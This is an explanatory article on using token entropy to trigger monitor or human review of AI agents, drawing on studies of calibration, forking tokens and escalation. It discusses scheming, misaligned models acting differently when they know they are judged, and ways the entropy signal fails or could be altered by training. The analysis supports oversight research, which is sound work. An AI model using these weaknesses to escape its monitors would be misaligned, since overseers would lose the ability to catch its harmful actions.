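# Using token-level uncertainty to decide when monitors or overseers should step in

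## What it means to intervene when a model is undecided

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Often one token gets nearly all of the probability, but sometimes several share it and one of them is chosen at random. Many models now work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by running commands, reading files and calling other software. One proposal for overseeing agents is to intervene when the acting model, the one doing the task, looks undecided because its probability is spread over several tokens. A second model then checks its next action, the acting model has to try again, or a person reviews the action. "Undecided" here describes only the probabilities and implies nothing about what, if anything, the model experiences.

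### Tokens, sampling and entropy

A token is usually a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) gives the example of the word "uncertainty", which may become three tokens, "un", "certain" and "ty". The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary based on all the text so far. The software then usually draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The new token joins the text, and the calculation starts over. Two runs on the same request can therefore diverge, and one early draw can change the whole outcome because every later probability depends on the text already there.

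Token entropy measures how far the probabilities spread at one step:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over all the tokens that could come next, p is the probability of each, and the base-2 logarithm gives a result in bits. Suppose an agent is about to name a command and gives "copy" a probability of 0.9 and "delete" 0.1. The two terms are 0.9 × 0.152 and 0.1 × 3.322, so the entropy H is 0.47 bits. With three commands at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the terms are 0.500, 0.521 and 0.464, which add up to 1.49 bits. This is close to the maximum for three options, which is 1.58 bits when all are equally likely. The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability.

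Entropy is computed from the probabilities of all the possible next tokens, so it is the same whichever token the model samples. Some other measures depend on the sampled token. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* scores each word by one minus its probability, so if "copy" has a probability of 0.9 and "delete" has 0.1, "copy" would score 0.1 and "delete" 0.9. Both kinds of measure are called token-level uncertainty, and neither accounts for meaning. A 0.9/0.1 split between "copy" and "delete" has the same entropy as a 0.9/0.1 split between "the" and "a".

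### From grading answers to steering agents

These measures were first used to attach a confidence score to a model's finished answer, so that readers could discount answers with low scores. In *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) survey how researchers began using uncertainty to change what the model does while it is still working. Their main argument for the change is that a score at the end comes too late to repair an early error, which can derail the rest of a long chain of reasoning. It also comes too late to help an agent with decisions it must make along the way, such as whether to rely on what it has learned or run a search.

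UnCert-CoT, one method in the survey, is for writing code. At the start of a new line, it measures uncertainty using either the entropy of the next token or the gap between the leading candidates. If uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the model reasons in writing before it codes the line. Otherwise, it writes the line directly. Another method has an agent draft an answer and call a search tool only if the draft looks uncertain. A third tracks uncertainty across steps and uses more reasoning where it is high, which cut computation by over half while improving accuracy. All three aim to improve answers or use fewer resources. Using the same methods to protect people from an agent's actions is a further step, and work on agents is recent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) classified 120 papers and found hardly any on agents from before 2024.

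### Why checking has to be selective

An agent may take thousands of steps on a long job, and people can review few of them. Developers have tried having agents ask for approval at each risky step, with discouraging results. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users review carelessly. But Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replace one prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these requests, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

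The exact figures deserve some caution because Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and testers in an artificial environment had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Even so, the company's usage data point the same way. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people do look when the question is rare and important.

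Large-scale monitoring already works by selecting cases for closer review. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI ran an automated monitor over tens of millions of its internal coding agents' runs in five months, and about 1,000 conversations set off alerts that went to human teams. Many of those came from deliberate internal tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the general design for Google DeepMind, in which a system that costs little to run checks everything and passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to more capable, more expensive systems. Suspicion and unclarity are separate reasons to review a case. Anthropic's automated check selects commands that appear dangerous, regardless of how sure the acting model was. A trigger based on uncertainty selects unclear cases instead, and to be useful it has to find trouble that a check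 for danger would miss, or find it at lower cost.

### The chain from signal to result

The proposal has four parts. A signal, such as token entropy, gives each step a number. A threshold determines whether that number triggers an intervention. In the intervention, the software either discards the step and lets the model write it again, or passes the decision to a stronger model or a person. The result is whatever the intervention changed. Suppose an agent is clearing space on a company's server. The token that names the command has an entropy of 1.49 bits, above the threshold of 1 bit, so the run pauses and a larger model reads the proposed command. If the larger model notices that the folder holds the only copy of some records, the process has worked. If it approves the deletion, or if the agent was going to choose "copy" anyway, the pause delayed the run without improving the result.

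The right threshold depends on how much harm errors cause, how much work reviews take, and how common failures are. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes the basic choice as weighing the harm of a wrong action against the human labour that escalation requires. It finds that language models, when left to make this choice themselves, do so inconsistently and estimate their own reliability poorly. These findings are a reason to place the rule for escalating outside the acting model.

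### Measuring a signal: AUROC and calibration

Researchers usually report how good a signal is as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. Suppose a monitor gives three failed runs the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two successful runs 0.5 and 0.2. The failure has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a failure and a success, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

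A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about eighty of a hundred answers given 80% confidence are correct. A well-calibrated signal can still be useless for choosing which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 0.6 for every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers all get the same score.

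For factual questions, Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a signal with an AUROC of 0.71, withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also withheld 52% of the correct answers. An overseer relying on a similarly weak signal would often interrupt work that was going fine.

An agent can be well calibrated at each step and still be miscalibrated on the whole task. Lin and colleagues prove this with a two-step agent that needs both steps to succeed. Each step succeeds half the time and has a confidence of 0.5, so each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two confidences gives the task a 0.25 chance of success. But if a single coin toss decides both steps, the true chance is 0.5, and if the second step succeeds only when the first fails, it is zero.

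The link between the uncertainty signal and the result of intervening is the hardest to establish. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested it directly in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They took 1,864 recorded agent runs, went back to every step except the last, intervened there in each of four ways (a prompt to reflect, a critic's feedback, an action from a stronger model, or advice drawn from past failures) and let the agent continue to the end. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, 14 uncertainty measures combined could identify failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the order in which any one measure ranked the steps of a run was almost unrelated to how much an intervention at each step gained. The highest median correlation, for advice from past failures, was 0.15. Intervening at a random step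 of a run that would have succeeded also lowered the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.14 on average with one model and 0.32 with the other.

Li and colleagues left out measures that need several fresh samples at every step, so their result does not show how well those would work. They also show that a monitor trained on the measured outcomes, with a limit on how many successful runs it disturbed, raised scores by an average of 7.8 points over the agent left alone. The monitor had learned to predict the gain from stepping in, which Lin and colleagues call the intervention advantage. This gain can be zero for a run that is certain to fail, if no intervention can rescue it.

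### Whose uncertainty, and about what

This literature uses "uncertainty" for three different things, and all three can occur in the server example. The agent may lack information about whether a folder contains the only copy of some records, which is doubt about a fact. It may have that information and still divide its probability evenly between archiving the folder and deleting it, which is indecision between actions. A monitor that reads the agent's work may also be very unsure whether the deletion is part of the job, even when the agent has put 0.99 on "delete". Token entropy, measured on the acting model, mixes factual doubt with indecision and doesn't measure the monitor's doubt, but Shah and colleagues want to use the monitor's doubt for escalation. Their monitors are usually weaker and cheaper to run than the models they oversee, so a monitor has to recognise the cases it can't judge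 and pass them on.

Factual doubt needs to be distinguished from the other reason a model's probability spreads, which is that several continuations are equally good. Doubt from missing knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty, and spread from variation in the task itself is called aleatoric uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, where no amount of further training or context would let a model do better than 50%. This kind of uncertainty is common in language. For example, a model that has learned the capital of France may still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

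There is an exact way to split the two, if one has a collection of plausible models in place of a single one:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement between the models

The average entropy is the aleatoric part and the disagreement is the epistemic part. Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question. If both give each answer a 50% probability, the averaged prediction has 1 bit of entropy, all of it aleatoric. If one model puts all its probability on yes and the other puts all of it on no, the average is still 50/50 with 1 bit of entropy, but all of it is epistemic. An operator, however, normally has only one trained model, so the disagreement term is zero by construction. As Lin and colleagues point out, the formula then attributes all the spread to variation in the task, even when a lack of knowledge caused it.

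The right intervention depends on why the model is undecided. If an instruction has several valid readings, the remedy is to ask the user which one they meant. If a fact is missing, the remedy is to search for it or ask someone who knows. If the model is only choosing between two phrasings of the same answer, no intervention is needed, and a trigger that fires wastes a review. Semantic entropy is meant to exclude these harmless cases by grouping sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, can also provide information that the output probabilities leave out.

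### Honest mistakes and deliberate misconduct

An overseer wants the trigger to catch both mistakes and knowing misbehaviour. Shah and colleagues give the example of a mistake by an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line by overloading it, unaware that the line needs maintenance. Their example of knowing misbehaviour is a system that gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny, even though it has information showing that they are wrong.

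Scheming is the covert form of that misbehaviour, in which the model deliberately works against its overseers' aims while appearing to cooperate. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) define it as the "covert pursuit of misaligned goals", so a model that openly ignores an instruction is misaligned but not scheming. They searched transcripts posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026 and found 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour, none of them catastrophic. AI control is the field that develops safety measures meant to hold even if the model works against them.

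Evidence about mistakes may not apply to scheming. A model that does not know the answer has little reason to prefer one candidate over another, so its ignorance might show in the token probabilities. Even then the signal is unreliable, because models also make confident errors, which Yona and colleagues call "honest mistakes". A model that has settled on a harmful action has no such reason to spread its probabilities. Li and colleagues studied agents that failed at app tasks, household chores and shopping. Their AUROC of 0.73 comes from the app tasks alone and does not estimate how well the same signal would detect sabotage.

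Methods can also fail to transfer in the other direction. Yona and colleagues cite work in which models trained to confess learned to admit intentional violations, but the training did not carry over to factual errors, presumably because a model cannot report an error that it does not represent as one. Shah and colleagues warn that a misaligned model may also work out that it is being judged and behave differently as a result. An agent that merely made a mistake, such as overlooking a worn-out power line, has no reason to do this.

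## Token entropy: how it is computed and what raises it

Token entropy takes little extra computation to collect, because a model already computes the probabilities in order to write each token. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports that exporting it adds about 2.4% to the cost of running the model. Using it is harder, because a long agent run can produce tens of thousands of entropy values, and a trigger needs one number per step to compare with its threshold. There are several ways to calculate that number, and they can identify different steps as the most uncertain.

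### From raw scores to probabilities

At each position in the text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. The software divides the scores by a setting called the temperature and converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

Here zᵢ is the raw score of token i and τ is the temperature. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most likely token, which lowers the entropy. At a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1, the earlier split of 0.9 on "copy" and 0.1 on "delete" becomes 0.96 and 0.04, and its entropy drops from 0.47 to 0.25 bits. A threshold chosen at one temperature will therefore trigger intervention at the wrong times at another. The threshold's value also depends on the unit, since some papers use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits.

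Often an overseer sees only the k most likely tokens, where k might be 5, 10 or 20. The usual remedy is to renormalise, dividing the k probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1. This does little harm when the missing tokens have almost no combined probability, but it can hide a lot of uncertainty when they have more. Suppose an agent has to name a file. The five leading names have probabilities of 0.40, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and 500 other names share the remaining half equally. The full entropy is 6.03 bits. After renormalising, the leading name has a probability of 0.80 and the entropy is 1.09 bits, so the model looks fairly certain despite having hundreds of options. Renormalised entropy is never higher than the full entropy, and with five tokens it cannot exceed 2.32 bits.

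The gap between the two highest probabilities needs even less data, and a smaller gap means more uncertainty. The gap is 0.36 in the file example and zero for an even split between "copy" and "delete". The even split is therefore the more uncertain case by this measure, whereas the file example is more uncertain by full entropy, at 6.03 bits against 1 bit. For a choice between two commands, the gap is arguably the better guide, because a long tail of unlikely alternatives hardly affects it. It is a worse guide for the file name, where the wide gap makes the leading option look safe even though the model will pick something else 60% of the time.

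### From single tokens to whole steps

An agent's turn is everything it writes before the next tool result arrives, which may be dozens or hundreds of tokens. The table shows scores in bits for three invented turns of 40 tokens each.

| Turn | Highest single token | Highest 4-token average | Highest 16-token average | Average of the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 1.5, the rest at 0.1 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
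| Eight tokens in a row at 1.0, the rest at 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Every token at 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The maximum gives its top score to the first turn, the 4-token window to the second, and the average over the whole turn to the third. The maximum detects a single-token choice, such as the name of a command. But it reacts just as strongly when the model's probability is split between a comma and a full stop, and it tends to rise with length because a longer turn has more chances of a spike. The average dilutes the single choice with 39 routine tokens and gives its top score to a turn that may only be loosely worded. Mason and Anand also computed the standard deviation and the number of spikes, which they defined as tokens more than 1.5 standard deviations above the median.

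A sliding window is a compromise between the maximum and the average. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, tested several window lengths while training models that read both text and images. They wanted these models to reason longer on hard problems and less on easy ones, so they needed to detect the tokens at which a line of reasoning can branch. They averaged the entropy H over w consecutive tokens, starting from token t:

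H̄(t) = [H(t) + H(t+1) + … + H(t+w−1)] / w

Entropy measured over a window of tokens scored higher on F1 than single-token entropy, most clearly at high thresholds. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed tokens against false alarms. Single-token entropy reacted to punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of", and it could be very low at "but" or "however", where an argument changes direction. Windows of four to eight tokens worked best, while windows of 16 to 32 diluted the signal with predictable tokens.

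Applying this result to oversight requires some care, because Chen and colleagues were looking for places where reasoning branches, not for errors. A window also smooths out high entropy at a single token, which may be where an agent chooses between copying and deleting. Because the window runs forward from the token it scores, the score arrives a few tokens late, so the software has to hold back an action until the window is complete. If the position of the command name is known, it may be better to use the entropy at that token alone.

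### Where entropy rises in an agent's run

*Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (Meng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) plots token entropy along recorded agent runs. The paper designs a hidden mark that would let the owners of such recordings detect unauthorised use, which required finding where in a run a model's choices are most open. In runs on mathematics problems, software repairs from SWE-Smith, and short factual questions from SimpleQA that the agent answers by searching the web, entropy tended to peak at the start of an action and decline as the action went on. The model first has to settle which kind of action to take, and the rest of the command then follows fairly predictably. The pattern was less distinct on SimpleQA, where long and unpredictable web pages kept entropy high throughout.

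Routine actions also begin with a peak in entropy, so a fixed threshold could flag one harmless command after another. Comparing each peak with the usual height at the same kind of position makes more sense. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao et al., 2025) uses a baseline of this sort to train agents. The method records the entropy of the first few tokens of a run, records it again after each tool result, and subtracts the initial values from the later ones. If the rise is large enough, it starts extra attempts from that point, so that the agent practises more on the steps where it was less certain.

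Dong and colleagues chose this design after a pilot study of two agents, one with a search engine and one with a Python interpreter. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool result. It also tended to rise early in the reasoning, before any tool call, but stayed lower than after tool results. Search results raised it more than Python output did. They suggest that entropy rises because tool results differ from what the model would have written itself, and that web pages differ more than numerical output does.

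Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaDiana* that entropy often falls after tool feedback. They plotted entropy against the number of tokens since the tool result, so this finding and the finding that entropy jumps could both be true if entropy rises in the first tokens and then declines. The fall occurred whether runs ended in right or wrong answers. A fall in entropy after a search therefore doesn't show that the agent understood what it found, and a jump may show only that new information has arrived.

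### How far entropy tracks errors

The most direct support for using entropy as a warning comes from *Lost in Stories*, by Li, Guo and colleagues (2026). They had language models write stories from 2,000 prompts, most of them asking for 8,000 to 10,000 words, and used another model to find passages that contradicted something earlier in the same story. For two Qwen3 models, they compared the average entropy of these passages with that of the whole text. It was 12% higher in the contradictory passages for the larger model (1.28 bits, against 1.14 for the whole text) and 19% higher for the smaller one (1.28 against 1.07). They conclude that high local entropy should trigger a check.

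A difference between averages is weak support for that advice. Two groups can differ by 0.14 bits on average and still overlap almost completely, and the study gives no detection score such as an AUROC. It also compares the contradictory passages with all other text, when a comparison with other passages of the same kind would have been fairer. A contradiction usually involves a name, a date or a place, and such details may have high entropy even when they are right, because a story often doesn't determine them in advance.

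Coding agents show the opposite pattern. In *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues averaged the entropy of each turn, estimated from the ten most likely tokens. Three kinds of wasted effort were more common in turns with low entropy: exact repeats of the previous turn's tool calls, runs of at least 15 turns spent only searching and reading files, and calls that returned tool errors. Repeated calls may have low entropy because the command is already in the text, so each next token is easy to predict when the model copies it.

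They then used the finding in training, by penalising the fifth of turns with the lowest entropy. The penalty was one part of a larger method that raised the average share of solved tasks from 37.4% to 42.2% across three models and two benchmarks of real software problems. With the smallest model on one benchmark, removing only the low-entropy penalty cut the share from 40.0% to 37.8% and increased the tokens used per task from 4.5 to 4.9 million. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the agent's behaviour in these turns changed the results. A trigger that fires only on high entropy would miss an agent that keeps repeating itself without making progress.

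Even for one model on one set of questions, whether wrong runs have higher or lower entropy than right ones can depend on the harness. This is the software that organises calls to the model, runs its tools and keeps its history. Zhou and colleagues ran Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, on exam questions that combine images and text. Many of the wrong runs were long and low in entropy when the model answered directly without tools, and also when it ran under a harness called OpenCode. Under ZeroClaw, the wrong runs had higher entropy than the right ones on average, and under OpenClaw the two groups overlapped substantially. Entropy under OpenCode also varied with the number of tool calls. Wrong runs had their highest entropy at around four calls, but among runs with six or more calls, the right ones had higher entropy.

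The link between entropy and correctness can also change with difficulty. Chen and colleagues found that correct answers contained fewer high-entropy tokens than incorrect ones on easy problems, but more on hard problems. This makes sense if the model has to try several approaches before solving a hard problem. A high-entropy trigger would therefore interrupt the more promising runs on hard tasks, where help is most useful. Zhou and colleagues used renormalised probabilities, which hide part of the spread, so some of their reversals might look different with the full vocabulary. It would still be unwise to apply one agent's threshold, or even the assumption that high entropy is a bad sign, to another agent without checking it on that agent's own runs.

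### Unanswerable questions, refusals and citations

Entropy does better on the narrower task of separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Mason and Anand put 200 questions to four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half the questions had known answers, and the other half had none because they concerned invented people, fictional diseases, future events or nonexistent publications. Average entropy separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.757. This figure doesn't measure how well entropy finds errors in general, because a wrong answer to an answerable question still counts on the answerable side.

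The same study tested how much entropy helps when reviewers can check only some of the responses. Without any review, 75.8% of responses were acceptable, meaning either correct or an appropriate refusal. Checking the 10% of responses with the highest entropy, and replacing any fabrications among them with a refusal, raised this to 81.7%. Checking a random 10% would have given about 78.2%, and a perfect selection 85.8%, so selecting by entropy achieved a little under half of the possible gain over chance. Selecting the longest responses, which requires no access to token probabilities, gave 79.2%. When 30% of responses were checked, selecting by entropy gave 90.2% and selecting by length gave 87.6%.

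Mason and Anand describe three situations in which the signal fails, but they do not give separate measurements for each. In the first, the model confidently states something false. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, which can be as low for a false statement as for a true one. Mason and Anand's account of this is not entirely consistent. In one caption they describe plausible fabrications as high in entropy, and in another they describe fabricated responses as lower in entropy than answers to questions with known answers. Averaging over many kinds of fabrication may hide both patterns.

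A model trained to decline unanswerable questions writes "I don't know" with very low entropy, just as it writes a familiar fact. As models get better at declining, entropy becomes less useful for distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones. An appropriate refusal needs no review, so the low score does no harm there. But the trigger also won't fire when the model wrongly declines something it could have done.

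The signal reverses for citations, where real references tend to have higher entropy than invented ones. The model can fluently invent a plausible surname and year in a familiar format, but a real reference has specific details that it must get right, which spreads the probabilities more. A high-entropy trigger therefore sends more genuine citations than false ones to review. Mason and Anand propose looking up whether the cited work exists instead of using entropy. Adding such a lookup raised the overall result from 90.2% to 91.8% at the 30% budget but lowered it from 81.7% to 81.1% at the 10% budget. Only an eighth of the questions involved citations, so these overall results are weak evidence of how well the lookup worked on those questions.

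### What reinforcement learning does to entropy

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training software raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that earned a reward. Suppose a model starts with 0.6 on "copy" and 0.4 on "delete", and only the runs that copy are rewarded. Each update moves some probability to "copy", and by the time it reaches 0.95, the entropy has fallen from 0.97 to 0.29 bits. If faulty grading rewarded deletion instead, the model would end up with equally low entropy but favour "delete". Low entropy after such training therefore reflects which choice was rewarded, whether or not that choice was right.

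Entropy can rise during training before it falls. If the rewarded token starts at a probability of 0.1, entropy rises until the token reaches 0.5 and then declines. Training methods, including Dong and colleagues', also commonly penalize moving far from the starting model, which slows the concentration of probability. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning mostly changed the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy, which are the tokens a trigger depends on, and left the rest comparatively stable.

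In one training run, the number of high-entropy tokens per answer rose along with accuracy and answer length. Longer answers can contain more tokens of every kind, so the higher count doesn't show that average entropy rose. But a trigger that counts high-entropy tokens would have fired more and more often as the model improved. A threshold set before a round of training needs to be set again afterwards, whether entropy rises or falls.

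Developers can also train on entropy. Chen and colleagues add a penalty when a wrong answer has too many high-entropy tokens for an easy problem or too few for a hard one, and *Doing More with Less Tokens* penalises turns whose entropy is too low. Neither method was meant to deceive anyone, but both train the model to change the quantity an overseer would be reading. Mason and Anand argue that entropy is hard to fake because ordinary training can't change it without also changing how often the model is right, but they leave open whether a deliberate effort could break that link.

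### Working with few or no token probabilities

An overseer can compute token entropy only if it can see the token probabilities. According to Mason and Anand, the interfaces to early models such as GPT-3 returned these probabilities, while current frontier and reasoning models typically return only text. They present this as a general trend without reviewing individual providers, but elsewhere in the same paper they say that most interfaces expose entropy. An overseer therefore has to check whether the particular model and interface provide the probabilities, and a provider may later withdraw that access.

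Entropy is still useful when only a few token probabilities are available. Mason and Anand tested five further models on a commercial service that returned only the five most likely tokens. The AUROC for telling answerable from unanswerable questions ranged from 0.65 to 0.88. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the highest entropy in a response worked better than the average. The five models agreed less about which questions were uncertain than the four smaller models had (rank correlation of 0.36 versus 0.76). Mason and Anand attribute the lower agreement to the greater variety of models and the missing probabilities.

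If the provider returns no token probabilities, an overseer can switch to a model with downloadable weights, if one is good enough for the job, and run it on hardware that exposes the full probabilities. Alternatively, the provider could compute the signal and pass on only a score or a warning. This would keep the full probabilities private, but nobody outside could check the score. The overseer can also run an open model over the closed model's text and record the open model's entropy. That measures how predictable the text is to the open model, which may have high entropy at quite different points from the closed model.

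The text itself offers weaker clues. Response length alone had an AUROC of 0.63 in Mason and Anand's tests, and no combination of text features exceeded 0.70. Asking the models how confident they were gave 0.28 to 0.36, which is worse than guessing, because they stated the highest confidence when they were inventing an answer. Treating high stated confidence as the warning would turn those figures into 0.64 to 0.72, not far below entropy. But an overseer would first have to confirm that the model in question also states higher confidence when it invents answers, and a later version of that model might not do so.

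Mason and Anand also give a proof about the limits of text. Suppose a user asks about a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto. An honest model reports the study's conclusion if the study exists and declines to answer if it doesn't. A model that receives only the question will give each response the same probability in both cases. To be honest in both, it would have to report a conclusion with a probability of at least 1 − ε and decline with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerated failure rate. This is impossible for any ε below 0.5, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1.

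The proof is sound, but it also applies to entropy. A model given only the question has the same token probabilities, and so the same entropy, whether or not Dr. Yamamoto exists. In practice, entropy's usefulness depends on how training shaped the model's probabilities for real and invented studies. Someone has to look the study up to know for certain whether it is real.

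## Whether high-entropy tokens are where the outcome is decided

An entropy trigger rests on the assumption that when a model's probability is spread over several next tokens, the choice between them affects what happens later. Researchers can test this by going back to a point in a recorded response, inserting a different token and letting the model continue. If the model then tends to reach a different answer or action, they have found a forking token. This test takes many extra runs, while measuring entropy during the first run takes almost no extra computation, so entropy would be a very useful shortcut if high-entropy tokens and forking tokens coincided. The evidence so far suggests that forking tokens tend to have raised entropy, but that many high-entropy tokens affect only the wording.

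### Outcome distributions

The outcome distribution at some point in a response is the set of probabilities of the possible final answers or actions, given the text so far. Take the agent that is clearing space on a server. If 100 continuations from its current text end with the folder archived 70 times and deleted 30 times, the estimated distribution is 0.7 and 0.3. It is an average over the tokens that could come next:

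P(outcome | text) = Σ p(w) × P(outcome | text + w)

Here w is a possible next token and p(w) is its probability. Suppose the agent is about to describe the files as "temporary" or "client" files, with a probability of 0.5 each. After "temporary" it deletes the folder 55% of the time, and after "client" 5% of the time. The average is still 30%, but the token is a fork because the chance of deletion depends heavily on which word the agent uses. If deletion followed 30% of the time after either word, the token would still have 1 bit of entropy, but the choice of word would not change the chance of deletion.

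The amount a token settles about the outcome is the entropy of the outcome distribution before the token minus the average entropy after it. In the example, this is 0.88 − 0.64 = 0.24 bits. This amount cannot exceed the token's own entropy, so a token with an entropy of 0.05 bits settles at most 0.05 bits on average. Higher entropy raises this limit, but the token may still settle nothing.

Entropy is an average, so a low-entropy token can still decide the outcome in rare runs, which matters for oversight. If a token has a 99% chance of being "copy" and a 1% chance of being "delete", its entropy is only 0.08 bits, but one run in a hundred deletes the folder.

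### Forking Paths Analysis

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) finds forks by brute force. The model first writes one response, taking the most likely token each time, while the software records the leading alternatives at every position. The model then writes 30 continuations from each token that had a probability of at least 5%, for up to ten tokens per position. A second language model extracts the final answer from every continuation. Counting these answers gives an outcome distribution for each candidate token, and averaging these distributions, weighted by token probability, gives one for the position.

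In the last step, the software measures how far each position's distribution is from the one at the start, which gives a single series of distances for the response. A statistical model then tests whether the series has abrupt breaks, called change points, or is better described without any.

The clearest example is a question in which the model must identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", and the distribution of final answers collapsed onto that wrong answer. Mia Sara was born on June 19, 1967. The next reasoning step contained another false statement, about a film she was not in, but the answer was already fixed. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" led to completely different final answers.

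Confidence in the answer rose from about 40% at the first token to nearly 100% at the last, so a monitor that measured it at the end would have recorded high confidence in a false answer. A check at token 34 would have come at the right time.

In one physics question, checking for high entropy would have caught the fork. When the model was about to state an acceleration, it gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%, which puts the token's entropy at 1.2 bits or more. Its own equation in the previous sentence worked out to 8.9, but it wrote 9.8 and didn't correct it. In a word problem about money, the fork was an opening bracket, and a reviewer called to that token would have seen nothing worth checking. The leading answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket to add a detail that the answer didn't need, and $504 if it wrote "by" instead.

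Bigelow and colleagues analysed 30 items from each of seven tasks. The table also gives their second measure, survival, which is the chance that a response reaches its end without the model sampling an alternative that greatly changes the outcome distribution.

| Task | Items with a change point | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips, yes or no | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
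| Multiple-choice maths (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8k) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Short stories with a choice of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

With 30 items per task, the percentages are rough, and 63% could easily be 46% or 80%. In six of the seven tasks, most responses had no change point, yet survival was low everywhere, even for the coin flips. These results are compatible because change points are measured along the response the model wrote, while survival also counts the tokens it could have written. If 20 positions each have a 5% chance of a token that switches the outcome, the response avoids a switch only 36% of the time. Each of those positions could have an entropy of 0.29 bits, well below a threshold of 1 bit.

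The estimates count each continuation's probability twice, because likely continuations already turn up more often in a sample and the method then weights each one by its probability. A few of the 30 sampled continuations can therefore dominate the result. Unweighted counts would be a safer estimate of how often an agent would delete the folder.

The analysis used about a million tokens, or around $2, for each short response. The number of tokens grows roughly with the square of the response's length, because a longer response has more starting points and longer continuations. A run 100 times as long would take about ten billion tokens. The method is therefore a research tool for testing signals that need less computation. The researchers suggest that a model's internal activations might predict forks without any sampling.

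These percentages are dated because they come from GPT-3.5, which wrote short reasoning and rarely had room to correct itself. Current reasoning models often go back over their work, so a slip like "Mia" might no longer determine the answer. The study also didn't measure whether entropy was higher at the change points, so it shows that forks exist but not that entropy can be used to find them.

Some informal examples from a newer reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking, show similar jumps. The experimenter took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, cut it off after each token in turn and drew 20 continuations from each cut. In one case the success rate rose from about 30% to about 80% once the model had written a correct anatomical fact. The first word of that fact, "anterior", had a probability of only 14%. In another case the success rate rose from about 30% to over 80% when the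 model wrote "Option H", before it had done much reasoning about the options. These are hand-picked cases with few samples, so they illustrate forks in a newer model but can't be used to estimate how common forks are.

### The case for entropy as a marker

The idea that high-entropy tokens are forks owes much to Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. They had Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and recorded the entropy of over a million tokens. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672 (roughly 1 bit, if the paper uses natural logarithms). Tokens with high average entropy included "wait", "however" and "suppose", which open a new line of thought. Tokens with low average entropy were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

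They called the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy "forking tokens", whereas Bigelow and colleagues counted a token as a fork only if changing it changed the outcome. The evidence that high-entropy tokens also change the outcome is indirect. In one experiment, they varied the sampling temperature separately for the high-entropy tokens and the rest. Lowering it hurt accuracy more at the high-entropy tokens than elsewhere. Raising it did less harm at the high-entropy tokens than at the others, where it could produce nonsense. So the model is more accurate when sampling stays varied at high-entropy tokens, but that doesn't show how many of them change an answer.

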